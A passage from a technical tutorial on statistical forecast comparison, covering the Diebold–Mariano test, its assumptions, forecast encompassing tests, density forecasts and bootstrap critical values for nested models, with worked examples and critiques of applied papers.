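$$DM^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{T-1}{T}} \times \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\gamma_0/T}} = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\gamma_0/(T-1)}} = \frac{\bar d}{s/\sqrt{T}} ,$$

where $s^2 = T\hat\gamma_0/(T-1)$ is the usual sample variance, with divisor $T-1$. This is the one-sample t-test of whether the mean is zero. An analyst with one-step forecasts can therefore paste the loss differences into any t-test function and get the corrected DM test exactly.

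If the twelve forecasts had been one step ahead, the statistic would be 2.33, almost the same as the two-step statistic. The similarity is a coincidence, since the negative autocovariance raised the two-step statistic and the stronger correction lowered it by a similar amount.

### Choosing a direction and reading the sign

The p-values so far are two-sided, so they count large differences in favour of either forecast. If the analyst cares only whether forecast 2 is better, for instance because it is expensive and would replace forecast 1 only if it is more accurate, a one-sided test is appropriate. In the example, its p-value is 0.020, half the two-sided value. A one-sided test in the other direction would give 0.98.

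The analyst must choose the direction of a one-sided test before seeing the results. Someone who looks at the sign of the mean loss difference and then runs a 5% test in that direction will reject a true null hypothesis 10% of the time.

Papers also differ in which forecast comes first, and swapping the order reverses the sign of the statistic. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (Agyekum, 2026) compares machine-learning forecasts of Canadian inflation with those from ARIMA, a standard model that uses only the series' own past values. ARIMA is forecast 1, so a positive statistic favours machine learning. *Forecasting in the Fog* (Agyekum and Obese, 2026) compares machine-learning forecasts of US inflation with those from a Phillips curve, a regression on current inflation and unemployment. The machine-learning forecast comes first in that paper, so a positive statistic favours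 the Phillips curve.

Checking the sign of the DM statistic against the models' mean squared errors helps prevent misreading. Under squared error, the mean loss difference is the first model's mean squared error minus the second's, so the statistic must have the same sign as this difference. Agyekum's results fail this check at the three-month horizon. The root mean squared error is 1.089 for ARIMA and 1.156 for XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. The mean loss difference is therefore $1.089^2 - 1.156^2 = -0.15$, and the statistic should be negative. The paper reports +2.69, with a p-value of 0.010, and concludes that XGBoost is significantly more accurate. If the root mean squared errors and the DM statistic cover the same 57 months, at least one of these results must be wrong. The comparison with random forests, another tree-based method, has the same problem at that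 horizon.

### What the test assumes, and how failures show up

Each of the test's assumptions (a stable mean, a finite variance and dependence that dies out) tends to fail in a recognisable way.

The test assumes that the mean loss difference is stable, but relative accuracy often changes over time. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2024), in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, show that these changes make the usual variance estimate too large, because it treats movements in the mean as noise. If two forecasts are equally accurate on average over the sample, but each is better for part of it, the test's size falls to zero as the sample grows. The test can also miss a real difference in average accuracy.

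Suppose there are 100 loss differences whose mean is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second, plus independent noise of variance 1. Their average is about 0.5 and its true standard error is 0.10, so the statistic should be around 5. An analyst who treats these as twelve-month forecasts will include eleven autocovariances, and the jump in the mean makes each of them positive. The estimated standard error is then about 0.24 and the statistic about 2.

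A plot of the loss differences would show the jump, and a slow drift would appear as a trend. Both also produce positive autocorrelations (autocovariances divided by the variance) that decline slowly. Harvey and colleagues fix the problem by subtracting a local average, instead of the overall mean, from each loss difference before estimating the variance. Diebold adds that a series with visible breaks can still meet the assumption if good and bad spells recur in a stable long-run pattern, as they might with recessions.

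A change in only the variance of the loss differences is less serious, because the standard test stays valid in large samples. In a separate paper, Harvey, Leybourne and Zu propose two versions of the test that can gain power by estimating how the variance changes. But under squared error loss, a turbulent period that raises one forecast's error variance more than the other's also shifts the mean loss difference.

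The test requires the loss differences to have **finite variance**. Squared error makes this condition more demanding because the variance then depends on the fourth powers of the forecast errors. A violation shows up as one or two values far larger than the rest, which can hide a real difference in accuracy or create a spurious one. If someone mistyped the fifth value in the example as 11 instead of 1.1, the mean would rise from 0.35 to 1.18, but the corrected statistic would fall from 2.32 to 1.28 and the p-value would rise to about 0.23. In an ordinary t-test, as a single positive value grows without limit, the statistic approaches 1 whatever the other values are.

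If an extreme value is genuine, the analyst should report the test with and without it. Switching to absolute error would reduce its influence, but would also change the hypothesis.

The formula assumes that the loss differences are uncorrelated beyond lag $h-1$. Shin and Schor list several reasons why correlation may last longer, including forecasts that aren't optimal, misspecified models and estimated parameters. It can last longer even with optimal forecasts, because their errors are uncorrelated beyond lag $h-1$ but their squared errors may not be. In financial data, large errors tend to follow large errors of either sign. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) note in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* that this clustering adds autocorrelation to the loss differences and calls for more lags.

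The effect can be large. Shin and Schor compare professional forecasters' estimates of current-quarter US output growth with a no-change forecast over 40 quarters. The DM statistic is 2.79 with no autocovariances but 2.24 with a Newey–West estimate that includes a few lags, because the estimated long-run variance is about 55% larger. When lags beyond $h-1$ matter, the analyst can include more lags, preferably with the fixed-smoothing critical values designed for that case.

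### Checking the twelve-value example

A plot of the twelve differences shows no trend and no extreme value. The largest difference, 1.1, might still drive the result. Deleting it and treating the remaining eleven as consecutive lowers the mean to 0.28 and the corrected statistic to 2.23, with a p-value of almost exactly 0.05. The advantage of forecast 2 therefore does not depend on any single period, but removing one can make it only borderline significant.

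The autocorrelations are more troubling. For an uncorrelated series of this length, most should lie within about $\pm 2/\sqrt{12} = \pm 0.58$. The estimates are:

| Lag | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation | −0.08 | −0.80 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

The formula for two-step forecasts uses only lag 1, where there is almost no correlation, and omits lag 2, where the correlation is strong. Adding lag 2 would make the long-run variance $0.208 - 2 \times 0.198 = -0.19$. The test couldn't then be computed, because it requires the square root of the variance. This is a known problem with the equal-weight formula in short samples.

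A negative correlation at lag 2 and a positive one at lag 4 suggest a cycle of four periods. If the data are quarterly and start in a first quarter, the mean loss differences by quarter are 0.93, 0.17, −0.27 and 0.57. Forecast 2 is clearly better in first quarters and forecast 1 is slightly better in third quarters. If this pattern is real, the mean isn't stable, and the seasonal swings have inflated the variance estimate. The p-value of 0.04 would then understate the evidence that forecast 2 is better on average over whole years. But three values per quarter are too few to establish a seasonal pattern. The analyst should report the possible pattern alongside the p-value and test for it on new data.

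### What applied papers report and leave out

As is typical, the two inflation studies give the DM formula, apply the small-sample correction and list the statistics with their p-values, but do not plot the loss differences or report their autocorrelations. These omissions make some of the results hard to interpret.

Agyekum reports errors by sub-period, which allows a rough check of whether one period drives the mean loss difference. At the one-month horizon, ARIMA beats XGBoost with a statistic of −2.08 and a p-value of 0.042. The mean loss difference was −1.04 during the inflation surge from January 2021 to June 2023 and −0.15 in the disinflation that followed. The surge covers 30 of the 57 months but accounts for about 90% of ARIMA's total advantage. ARIMA had the lower error in both periods, but the size of the overall gap is a poor guide to its advantage in calmer times.

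Agyekum and Obese find a similar concentration of errors in US data, where a spike starting in 2021 dominates the full-sample averages. Their most striking result is for gradient boosting, another tree-based method, at six months. Its mean squared error is 58% lower than that of the Phillips curve over 206 forecasts, but the p-value is 0.097. They describe this as conventional significance, meaning the 10% level. A one-sided test would have given about 0.048. A plot of the loss differences would show whether the advantage was spread over many years or came mostly from the spike, which matters more to a forecaster than whether the p-value is below a threshold.

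Both papers also contain a statistic that failed. In Agyekum's comparison of ARIMA and XGBoost at the twelve-month horizon, the software returned "not a number". A negative long-run variance is a more likely cause than the near-zero variance in the loss differences to which the paper attributes the failure, because the formula adds eleven autocovariances estimated from only 45 values. The root mean squared errors are 3.320 for ARIMA and 0.943 for XGBoost, so the mean loss difference is 10.1. A near-zero variance would require ARIMA's squared error to exceed XGBoost's by almost exactly that amount in all 45 months.

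Agyekum and Obese report a statistic of about 394,000 at twelve months when comparing the same method trained on first-release data and on revised data. They attribute it to a near-zero variance, which their program replaced with a small minimum value, and sensibly do not treat it as a finding. They call their variance estimate "Newey–West-type", but the formula they print gives every lag full weight, so the estimate can be negative, which a true Newey–West estimate cannot. Replacing a negative estimate with the minimum value would produce the same enormous statistic. Printing the mean loss difference, the variance and the autocovariances would have shown which explanation is right.

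## Testing whether one forecast adds anything to another

To test whether forecast 1 encompasses forecast 2, an analyst can apply the Diebold–Mariano calculation to a different series, which comes from the formula for forecast 2's weight in the best combination of the two.

### The optimal weight

Suppose the analyst combines the two forecasts with weights that add up to one:

$$f_c = (1-\delta) f_1 + \delta f_2 .$$

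If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the forecast errors (outcome minus forecast), the combination's error is $e_1 - \delta(e_1 - e_2)$. Its mean squared error is

$$E[e_c^2] = E[e_1^2] - 2\delta\,E[e_1(e_1-e_2)] + \delta^2 E[(e_1-e_2)^2] .$$

As a function of $\delta$ this is a U-shaped curve, and its lowest point is at

$$\delta^* = \frac{E[e_1(e_1-e_2)]}{E[(e_1-e_2)^2]} = \frac{E[e_1^2] - E[e_1e_2]}{E[e_1^2] + E[e_2^2] - 2E[e_1e_2]} .$$

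At that weight, the mean squared error is lower than forecast 1's by the square of the numerator divided by the denominator.

For example, suppose the errors have mean zero, standard deviations of 1 and 1.05, and a correlation of 0.9. Then $E[e_1^2] = 1$, $E[e_2^2] = 1.1025$ and $E[e_1e_2] = 0.945$. The numerator is 0.055 and the denominator is 0.2125, so the optimal weight on forecast 2 is about 0.26, even though its mean squared error is 10% higher than forecast 1's. The combination's mean squared error is lower than forecast 1's by $0.055^2/0.2125 = 0.014$, or 1.4%.

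### Turning the weight into a test

Unless the two forecasts are identical, the optimal weight is zero exactly when its numerator is zero. The null hypothesis that forecast 1 encompasses forecast 2 is therefore

$$E[e_1(e_1 - e_2)] = 0 .$$

This is a claim about the mean of a series, so the analyst can compute $e_1(e_1-e_2)$ for each outcome and put it through the same steps as a loss difference, including the small-sample correction and the t distribution. The three rows that opened the calculation of the DM statistic give these values:

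| $e_1$ | $e_2$ | $e_1(e_1-e_2)$ | $e_2(e_2-e_1)$ | Loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.72 | −0.08 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| −0.35 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.65 | −0.3 |

The third column tests whether forecast 1 encompasses forecast 2, and the fourth tests the reverse.

The test is one-sided because analysts usually rule out negative weights. Harvey and colleagues (2017) reject encompassing only if the mean is significantly above zero. But the optimal weight can be negative. If the correlation in the example were 0.97 instead of 0.9, the optimal weight on forecast 2, $\delta^*$, would be −0.28. In a one-sided test, a negative weight is not evidence against encompassing.

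### Why not use a regression?

The obvious alternative is to regress $e_1$ on $e_1 - e_2$ and test whether the slope is zero, since the estimated slope is the sample version of $\delta^*$. *Tests for Forecast Encompassing* (Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold, 1998) found that this test is unreliable when the forecast errors aren't normally distributed and proposed robust alternatives.

The problem is the regression's standard error, because the usual formula assumes that the size of $e_1$ is unrelated to the size of $e_1 - e_2$. Under the null hypothesis, $e_1$ and $e_1 - e_2$ are uncorrelated. If they are also jointly normal, they are independent and the formula works. With fat-tailed errors, both tend to be large in the same periods. If they follow a joint t distribution with six degrees of freedom, the slope's true variance is twice what the formula gives. A one-sided 5% test would then reject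 a true null about 12% of the time, however large the sample. The DM calculation avoids this because it estimates the variance from the products $e_1(e_1-e_2)$.

Like loss differences, these products must have a finite variance. Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen (2026), in *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing*, include encompassing among the hypotheses for which extreme errors can invalidate the usual critical values. In their simulations of the DM test, a nominal 5% test rejected a true null up to 70% of the time, and larger samples didn't help. They recommend getting critical values by subsampling, which recomputes the statistic on many shorter stretches of the data.

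So far this section has taken the forecasts as given, but a claim about models at their true parameter values must also account for estimation error. *Encompassing Tests When No Model Is Encompassing* (West, 2000) studies regressions of the outcome on two models' forecasts when both models deserve some weight. Out of sample, the usual standard errors for the weights are too small, especially when the evaluation sample is large relative to the training sample. If one model contains the other, the encompassing statistic also has a non-standard distribution, as *Robust Tests for Factor-Augmented Regressions* (2025) notes.

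### Biased forecasts and unrestricted weights

A biased forecast can fail the test even if the other forecast contains no extra information. Suppose forecast 1 is too low by 0.5 on average, and forecast 2 adds 1 and random noise of variance 1 to forecast 1. The formula gives forecast 2 a weight of $0.5/2 = 0.25$, only because including forecast 2 raises the combined forecast. Adding a constant to the regression of $e_1$ on $e_1 - e_2$ corrects the bias directly, and the weight on forecast 2 falls to zero.

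Requiring the weights to add up to one can also mislead. Clements and Harvey (2006), in *Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts*, compare three regressions that researchers use to test encompassing, and show that they can give different answers. Imagine that the outcome is a signal $x$ plus unpredictable noise, where $x$ has mean zero and variance 1. Forecast 1 overreacts and predicts $2x$. Forecast 2 is $x$ plus its own noise of variance 1. An analyst who halved forecast 1 would have the best possible forecast, but only one of the regressions gives forecast 2 no weight:

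| Restriction | Regression (each with a constant) | Weight on forecast 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Outcome on both forecasts | 0 |
| Weights add up to one | $e_1$ on $e_1 - e_2$ | 0.5 |
| Weight on forecast 1 is one | $e_1$ on forecast 2 | −0.5 |

Clements and Harvey define encompassing by the unrestricted regression, but expect the other two to have more power when their restrictions are true. In their calculations, when the forecasts came from fitted models, all three gave the same conditions for encompassing. The conditions could differ when forecasters used their information inefficiently, so the choice probably matters most for surveys and judgemental forecasts. An analyst who would only average the two forecasts, and never rescale them, should use the second version, because its weight is the one such a combination needs.

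Rejecting encompassing doesn't show that forecast 2's predictor influences the outcome. Clements and Harvey found that a second forecast can help even when its predictor has no effect on the outcome and is uncorrelated with the variable that model 1 omits. Suppose the outcome is $x_1 + z$, model 1 uses only $x_1$, and model 2 uses only $x_2$. All three variables have variance 1. The correlation is −0.5 between $x_1$ and $z$, 0.5 between $x_1$ and $x_2$, and zero between $x_2$ and $z$. The best linear forecast from the two predictors is $(x_1 + x_2)/3$, with a mean squared error of 0.67, compared with 0.75 for the best linear forecast from $x_1$ alone. The second predictor helps because it tracks the part of $x_1$ that $z$ doesn't offset.

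### Testing in both directions

The analyst can also test whether forecast 2 encompasses forecast 1, using the series $e_2(e_2-e_1)$. There are four possible results:

| "1 encompasses 2" | "2 encompasses 1" | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | Rejected | Each forecast adds something to the other, so a combination should help |
| Not rejected | Rejected | Forecast 1 adds something to forecast 2, but the reverse is unproven |
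| Rejected | Not rejected | Forecast 2 adds something to forecast 1, but the reverse is unproven |
| Not rejected | Not rejected | The data can't show which forecast adds something to the other |

It is tempting to read the last row as saying that the forecasts encompass each other and are interchangeable. This is impossible unless they are identical. Adding the two series gives

$$e_1(e_1-e_2) + e_2(e_2-e_1) = (e_1-e_2)^2 ,$$

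and taking expectations gives

$$E[e_1(e_1-e_2)] + E[e_2(e_2-e_1)] = E[(e_1-e_2)^2] .$$

Since $e_1 - e_2 = f_2 - f_1$, the right-hand side is the average squared gap between the forecasts. If both null hypotheses were true, this average would be zero and the forecasts would always coincide. So if the forecasts differ, at least one null is false. Dividing the equation by its right-hand side shows that the optimal weights on the two forecasts add up to one, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. If neither null is rejected, at least one test has therefore failed to reject a false null, usually because the sample is too small.

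The example with standard deviations of 1 and 1.05 shows how often this happens. Both nulls are false there, since the optimal weights are 0.74 and 0.26. If the errors are normal and independent over time, a normal approximation suggests that 5% tests on 20 outcomes would reject neither null about half the time. With 100 outcomes, they would almost always reject at least one null, but would reject both only about a quarter of the time. About two-thirds of the time, they would reject only the null that forecast 2 encompasses forecast 1. An analyst who then took the failure to reject the other null as proof that forecast 1 encompasses forecast 2 would drop forecast 2 and lose the 1.4% improvement. The analyst would need about 440 outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting that forecast 2 adds something.

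*At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction* (2026) tests whether its recession forecasts encompass those of a benchmark. It runs a probit regression (a model for yes-or-no outcomes) on both forecasts and checks whether the benchmark's coefficient is significant. An insignificant coefficient would be expected if the benchmark added nothing, but because recessions are rare, the coefficient would often be insignificant even if the benchmark added a little. A confidence interval for the coefficient would help to distinguish the two cases.

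Subtracting the two series instead of adding them gives $e_1^2 - e_2^2$, the loss difference under squared error. If the forecasts have the same mean squared error, the two series therefore have the same mean, which is half the average squared gap. The optimal weight is then 0.5, unless the forecasts are identical. So when two different forecasts are equally accurate, both encompassing nulls are false.

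The gain from combining two forecasts depends on the correlation between their errors. If the forecasts are unbiased and equally accurate, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, averaging them lowers the mean squared error by a fraction $(1-\rho)/2$. That is 5% when the correlation is 0.9 and 0.5% when it is 0.99. Because a large sample can make a trivial improvement statistically significant, the analyst should report the estimated weight and improvement alongside the p-value.

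### Do encompassing tests help to choose forecasts to combine?

Rejecting encompassing shows that some combination would have lower expected loss, but the analyst still has to estimate the weight. Doing so from $T$ independent outcomes raises the expected mean squared error of later forecasts by a fraction of roughly $1/T$. With 100 outcomes, this offsets about 1 percentage point of the 1.4% improvement in the example. With fewer than about 70, forecast 1 alone would be more accurate on average. A simple average needs no estimation, but in the example it improves on forecast 1 by only 0.2%.

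An analyst could instead use encompassing tests to discard weak forecasts and give equal weight to the rest. *Forecast Combination Based on Multiple Encompassing Tests in a Macroeconomic DSGE System* (Costantini, Gunter and Kunst, 2010) tests this approach on 10,000 simulated economies. The data come from a type of macroeconomic model that central banks use, and four simpler models forecast output. One uses only past output, and each of the others adds inflation, the interest rate, or factors that summarise many variables.

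For each of the four models, they regressed its forecast error on the differences between that error and each of the other three models' errors. They then used an F-test to test the hypothesis that the other three models should all get zero weight in a combined forecast. They dropped the models for which the test rejected this hypothesis and averaged the forecasts from the rest. If the test rejected it for all four models or for none, they averaged all four.

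One step ahead, this procedure rarely beat a simple average of all four models, and the two methods differed by about 2% at most. At horizons of three and four, it usually beat the average. The strictest significance level tested, 1%, generally worked best. The differences were small partly because the two methods often produced the same forecast. One step ahead, the forecasts matched in about 90% of small samples and 70% of large ones, but at a horizon of four they matched in only around 30% of large samples.

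*Forecast combinations in a DSGE-VAR lab* (Costantini, Gunter and Kunst, 2014), a more elaborate study by the same authors, used a simulation designed to resemble real data more closely, with 10,000 to 50,000 repetitions depending on the sample size. It also included Bates–Granger weights, which are inversely proportional to each model's past mean squared error, and a hybrid that used tests to drop some models and then applied Bates–Granger weights to the rest.

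For one-step-ahead forecasts, the hybrid was best with 100 or more observations and plain Bates–Granger weights were best with fewer. The simple average came last in larger samples, but by less than 1%. At horizons of three and four, testing first and then using equal weights beat the simple average at every sample size. Bates–Granger weights did better still, and the hybrid was usually best. The differences reached about 3% at a horizon of four with 100 observations.

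These benefits did not carry over to US data. Costantini and colleagues repeated the exercise on 236 quarters from 1955 to 2013, and the simple average performed best. One step ahead, DM tests found no significant differences between the combination methods. At longer horizons, the methods that kept all four models were significantly better with training windows of 100 quarters and sometimes with windows of 120. The methods that dropped models were significantly better only rarely, with windows of 40. Every combination beat the individual models by a wide margin.

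The authors attribute this to one model dominating in large simulated samples, while in the US data all four were similarly good and each contained something useful. The elimination rule is poorly suited to the US data because it drops a model when the others add something to it, even if that model also adds something to them. In the two-forecast example, a 5% version of the rule with 100 outcomes would drop forecast 2 about two-thirds of the time, although it should get a quarter of the weight. Dropping useful models in this way may also be why the strict 1% level, which drops fewer models, worked best.

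Testing has a similarly mixed record for selecting a single model. Costantini and Kunst (2021), in *On using predictive-ability tests in the selection of time-series prediction models*, found some gains in small simulated samples from requiring a significant difference in accuracy. In many cases, however, choosing the model with the better record in the training sample, without any test, worked best. When combining forecasts, the sensible default is to average all reasonable ones and drop one only if strong evidence shows it is much worse than the others.

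### Probability and density forecasts

The same test works for probability forecasts. For a yes-or-no event, the analyst codes the outcome as 1 or 0, and the error is the outcome minus the forecast probability. Clements and Harvey show that the condition for encompassing is the same whether the analyst scores these forecasts by squared error or by the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome.

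Many surveys ask for a density forecast, which assigns a probability to each of several ranges, or bins. Coroneo, Iacone and Profumo (2023), in *Survey density forecast comparison in small samples*, extend the encompassing test to these forecasts. Each forecast error is a list of numbers, one per bin, and the test uses the sum of $e_1(e_1-e_2)$ over the bins.

Suppose there are three bins and the outcome falls in the second. Forecast 1 gave the bins probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and forecast 2 gave them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Forecast 1's errors are −0.2, 0.5 and −0.3, and forecast 2's are −0.1, 0.2 and −0.1. The sum is $0.02 + 0.15 + 0.06 = 0.23$. This version corresponds to the quadratic probability score, which ignores how far a wrong bin is from the outcome. The ranked probability score accounts for distance by using cumulative probabilities, which give a sum of 0.08.

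Risk managers often need only the lower tail of a distribution. They forecast value at risk, a loss they expect to exceed only rarely, and expected shortfall, the average loss when that happens. In *Encompassing Tests for Value at Risk and Expected Shortfall Multi-Step Forecasts*, Dimitriadis, Liu and Schnaitmann (2020) developed encompassing tests for the two together. Some of the tests combine forecasts using weights restricted to between zero and one, which puts the null hypothesis at the edge of the permitted range. Ordinary critical values don't apply there, so they derived new ones.

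Coroneo and colleagues applied their test to the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, using 80 quarterly rounds from 2000 to 2019. One benchmark was a normal distribution with the historical mean and variance. The table shows some of their results under the ranked probability score. A positive equal-accuracy statistic means the survey was more accurate, and a positive encompassing statistic means adding the benchmark would have improved the survey forecast. Asterisks mark significance at the 5% level in one-sided tests with fixed-smoothing critical values.

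| Forecast | Rounds | Equal accuracy | Survey encompasses benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth, two years ahead | 2000–2019 | −1.39 | 2.69* |
| Inflation, one year ahead | 2000–2009 | −1.05 | 3.61* |
| Inflation, one year ahead | 2010–2019 | 1.24 | −0.08 |

In the first two rows, the test of equal accuracy detects no significant difference between the survey and the benchmark, but the encompassing test shows that combining the survey with the benchmark would have produced better forecasts than the survey alone.

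*Density forecast comparison in small samples* (Coroneo, Iacone and Profumo, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, also reports the means behind these statistics and the estimated weights. For output growth two years ahead, the benchmark's loss was lower by 0.28 on average, and the encompassing series had a mean of 0.30. The two encompassing means must differ by the same amount as the losses, so the mean in the other direction was only about 0.02. The survey therefore seems to have added almost nothing to the benchmark, whose estimated weight was 0.92. That weight was 1.00 in the first ten years and 0.45 in the next ten, which fits the authors' conclusion that the survey improved after the financial crisis.

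Another benchmark reused the previous quarter's survey. For unemployment one year ahead, the encompassing statistic was −4.18. The authors conclude that the old survey contained no additional information. But a value this far below zero suggests that giving the old survey a negative weight could have improved the new one, by pushing it further in the direction it had just moved. With density forecasts, however, a negative weight can produce negative probabilities.

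## Comparing a model with a larger model that contains it

Forecasters often compare models to decide whether a predictor is worth adding. For example, an economist might forecast inflation from its own past values, then add unemployment to the model and check whether the forecasts improve. The first model is nested in the second, because setting the coefficients on unemployment to zero turns the larger model into the smaller one. In this section, forecast 1 always comes from the smaller model, so a positive loss difference favours the larger model.

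### Why the usual test breaks down

Suppose unemployment has no predictive value, so its true coefficients are zero. At the true parameter values, the two models then make identical forecasts. The loss differences are therefore all zero, and so is their variance. Shin and Schor list a positive long-run variance among the conditions for the DM statistic to be normal, and nesting violates this condition.

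In practice the analyst has to estimate the coefficients, so the forecasts differ slightly and the software still returns a number. The earlier comparison between a zero forecast and an estimated mean shows what is wrong with that number. Let the outcome $y$ be pure noise with variance 1, and let $\bar y$ be the average of the last $R$ observations. The loss difference is

$$y^2 - (y - \bar y)^2 = 2y\bar y - \bar y^2 .$$

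The loss differential has mean $-1/R$ and standard deviation about $2/\sqrt{R}$, both of which shrink towards zero as the training window $R$ grows. With $T$ forecasts, the standard error of the mean is about $2/\sqrt{RT}$, so the DM statistic is centred near $-\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{T/R}$ instead of zero. This centre is −0.5 when the evaluation and training samples are equally long, and −1 when the evaluation sample is four times as long. With $k$ useless parameters, the shift is $\sqrt{k}$ times as large.

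Tests of nested models are one-sided, because at the true parameter values the larger model cannot be worse. A negative shift in the test statistic therefore makes rejections too rare. Clark and McCracken (2001), in *Evaluating Direct Multi-Step Forecasts*, simulated US output growth and added a useless predictor, the gap between long and short interest rates, to the larger model. With 60 training and 120 evaluation observations, a DM test of one-step forecasts at the 10% level rejected only 1.4% of the time. They found normal critical values reliable only when the ratio of evaluation to training observations, $T/R$, was below about 0.1, so five years of forecasts would require at least about fifty years of training data.

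This breakdown affects tests of claims about models at their true parameters. The ordinary test is still suitable for comparing methods that use a rolling window of fixed length, because estimation error keeps the variance positive.

### Four statistics

Let $\bar d$ be the mean difference in squared errors, $\bar c$ the mean of the encompassing series $e_1(e_1 - e_2)$, and $\hat\omega_d^2$ and $\hat\omega_c^2$ the long-run variances of the two series. $\text{MSE}_2$ is the larger model's mean squared error. The four standard statistics are

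$$\text{MSE-t} = \frac{\sqrt{T}\,\bar d}{\hat\omega_d}, \qquad \text{MSE-F} = \frac{T\,\bar d}{\text{MSE}_2}, \qquad \text{ENC-t} = \frac{\sqrt{T}\,\bar c}{\hat\omega_c}, \qquad \text{ENC-F} = \frac{T\,\bar c}{\text{MSE}_2} .$$

MSE-t is the DM statistic, and ENC-t is the test of whether forecast 1 encompasses forecast 2. The F versions of these statistics divide by the larger model's mean squared error, which stays well above zero, instead of by a variance that goes to zero.

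Clark and McCracken (1999), in *Tests of Equal Forecast Accuracy and Encompassing for Nested Models*, applied all four to US inflation. The smaller model used two lags of the change in inflation, and the larger one added two lags of the change in unemployment among prime-age men. They had 115 quarters of training data and made 46 forecasts. The mean squared error was 0.420 for the smaller model and 0.412 for the larger.

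| Statistic | Value | 10% critical value | Equal accuracy at the true parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE-F | 0.839 | 1.029 | Not rejected |
| MSE-t | 0.099 | 0.614 | Not rejected |
| ENC-F | 5.186 | 1.019 | Rejected |
| ENC-t | 1.112 | 1.086 | Narrowly rejected |

With the normal critical value of 1.282, ENC-t would not have rejected either. Because the encompassing tests are more powerful, Clark and McCracken concluded that unemployment probably has some predictive value. They also noted that both models failed tests for stable coefficients, which might have weakened the out-of-sample evidence.

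### Where the critical values come from

The distributions of these statistics have no simple formula, so Clark and McCracken simulated them. For one-step forecasts, the critical values depend on the number of extra parameters, the ratio $T/R$ and the type of training window. These are some of their 10% values for expanding windows:

| Extra parameters | $T/R$ | ENC-t | ENC-F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.056 | 0.335 |
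| 1 | 1 | 0.955 | 0.984 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.922 | 1.609 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1.219 | 0.776 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.132 | 2.169 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.090 | 3.513 |

The tables apply to linear models fitted by least squares and scored by squared error, and they are valid only if the variance of the errors doesn't depend on the predictors. At longer horizons, or when the variance changes with the predictors, the correct critical values depend on the data, so the analyst has to simulate them, usually with a bootstrap. The two t-statistics are an exception if the larger model has exactly one extra parameter.

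The choice of critical values can change the conclusion. In their study of multi-step forecasts, Clark and McCracken tested whether factory capacity utilisation helps to predict US inflation. For forecasts one quarter ahead, the MSE-t statistic was 1.02. Its one-sided p-value would be 0.15 under the normal distribution, but was 0.04 under their bootstrap.

### The bootstrap, step by step

A bootstrap for nested models creates artificial data in which the extra predictors are useless, then repeats the whole forecasting exercise on those data. Clark and McCracken (2010), in *Reality Checks and Comparisons of Nested Predictive Models*, proposed this version:

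1. Fit the larger model to the full sample and save the residuals.
2. Multiply each residual by its own random draw from a standard normal distribution. For forecasts more than one step ahead, first fit a moving-average model with $h-1$ lags, which splits the overlapping residuals into separate shocks. Multiply the shocks by the random draws and put the residuals back together.
3. Fit the smaller model to the full sample and add the new residuals to its fitted values. The results are the artificial outcomes. Leave all the predictors unchanged.
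4. Run the out-of-sample exercise on the artificial outcomes, refitting both models at every forecast origin, and compute the test statistic.
5. Repeat the random draws and the forecasting exercise several hundred times.
6. For a 5% test, reject the null hypothesis if the real statistic exceeds the 95th percentile of the artificial ones.

The third step imposes the null hypothesis, because only the smaller model's predictors affect the artificial outcomes. The random draws randomize the signs of the residuals but keep large residuals in the periods where they occurred, so volatile periods stay volatile. The residuals come from the larger model because, when the null is false, the smaller model's residuals contain the effect of the missing predictors.

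Clark and McCracken tested this bootstrap in simulations that compared a benchmark with the best of 16 or 127 larger models. In two of the three settings, a nominal 10% test of one-step-ahead forecasts had an average size of 10.8% for MSE-t and 9.8% for ENC-t. In the third, which imitated stock returns, the sizes were 15.0% and 13.1%. The predictors in that setting were very persistent and their shocks were correlated with returns, a combination that biases the estimated coefficients. Removing the correlation returned the sizes to around 10%.

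One shortcut is to resample the forecast errors without refitting the models. In the same simulations, the size of MSE-t with this shortcut never exceeded 1.2%. In one setting with 80 training and 80 evaluation observations, its power was 6.0%, compared with 43.3% with the full bootstrap.

The earlier multi-step study used a related bootstrap that also generates artificial predictors. The table shows how often tests at the 10% level rejected the null hypothesis when the interest-rate gap did not help to predict output growth (size) and when it did (power). There were 100 observations for training and 40 for evaluation.

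| Statistic | Horizon | Size, normal critical values | Size, bootstrap | Power, bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE-t | 1 | 4.0% | 9.0% | 49.8% |
| MSE-F | 1 | – | 9.4% | 64.2% |
| ENC-t | 1 | 9.3% | 10.1% | 73.8% |
| ENC-F | 1 | – | 13.8% | 88.6% |
| MSE-t | 12 | 16.1% | 8.3% | 18.3% |
| MSE-F | 12 | – | 9.2% | 29.0% |
| ENC-t | 12 | 25.9% | 9.1% | 21.3% |
| ENC-F | 12 | – | 10.3% | 33.9% |

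ENC-F has the most power at both horizons, although one step ahead, part of its advantage comes from rejecting slightly too often. Twelve steps ahead, the t-statistics with normal critical values reject far too often, because the 40 evaluation observations yield only 29 overlapping forecasts, too few to estimate the long-run variance well.

Even with correct critical values, a test can reject too often if the smaller model omits a relevant variable. In a simulation from the 1999 study, the outcome depended on two of its own lags, but an automatic selection criterion (SIC) often chose only one. The extra predictor was correlated with the missing lag, so it helped forecast the outcome even though it had no effect of its own. With 100 training and 40 evaluation observations, ENC-F rejected 34.4% of the time at the 10% level.

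### The Clark–West adjustment

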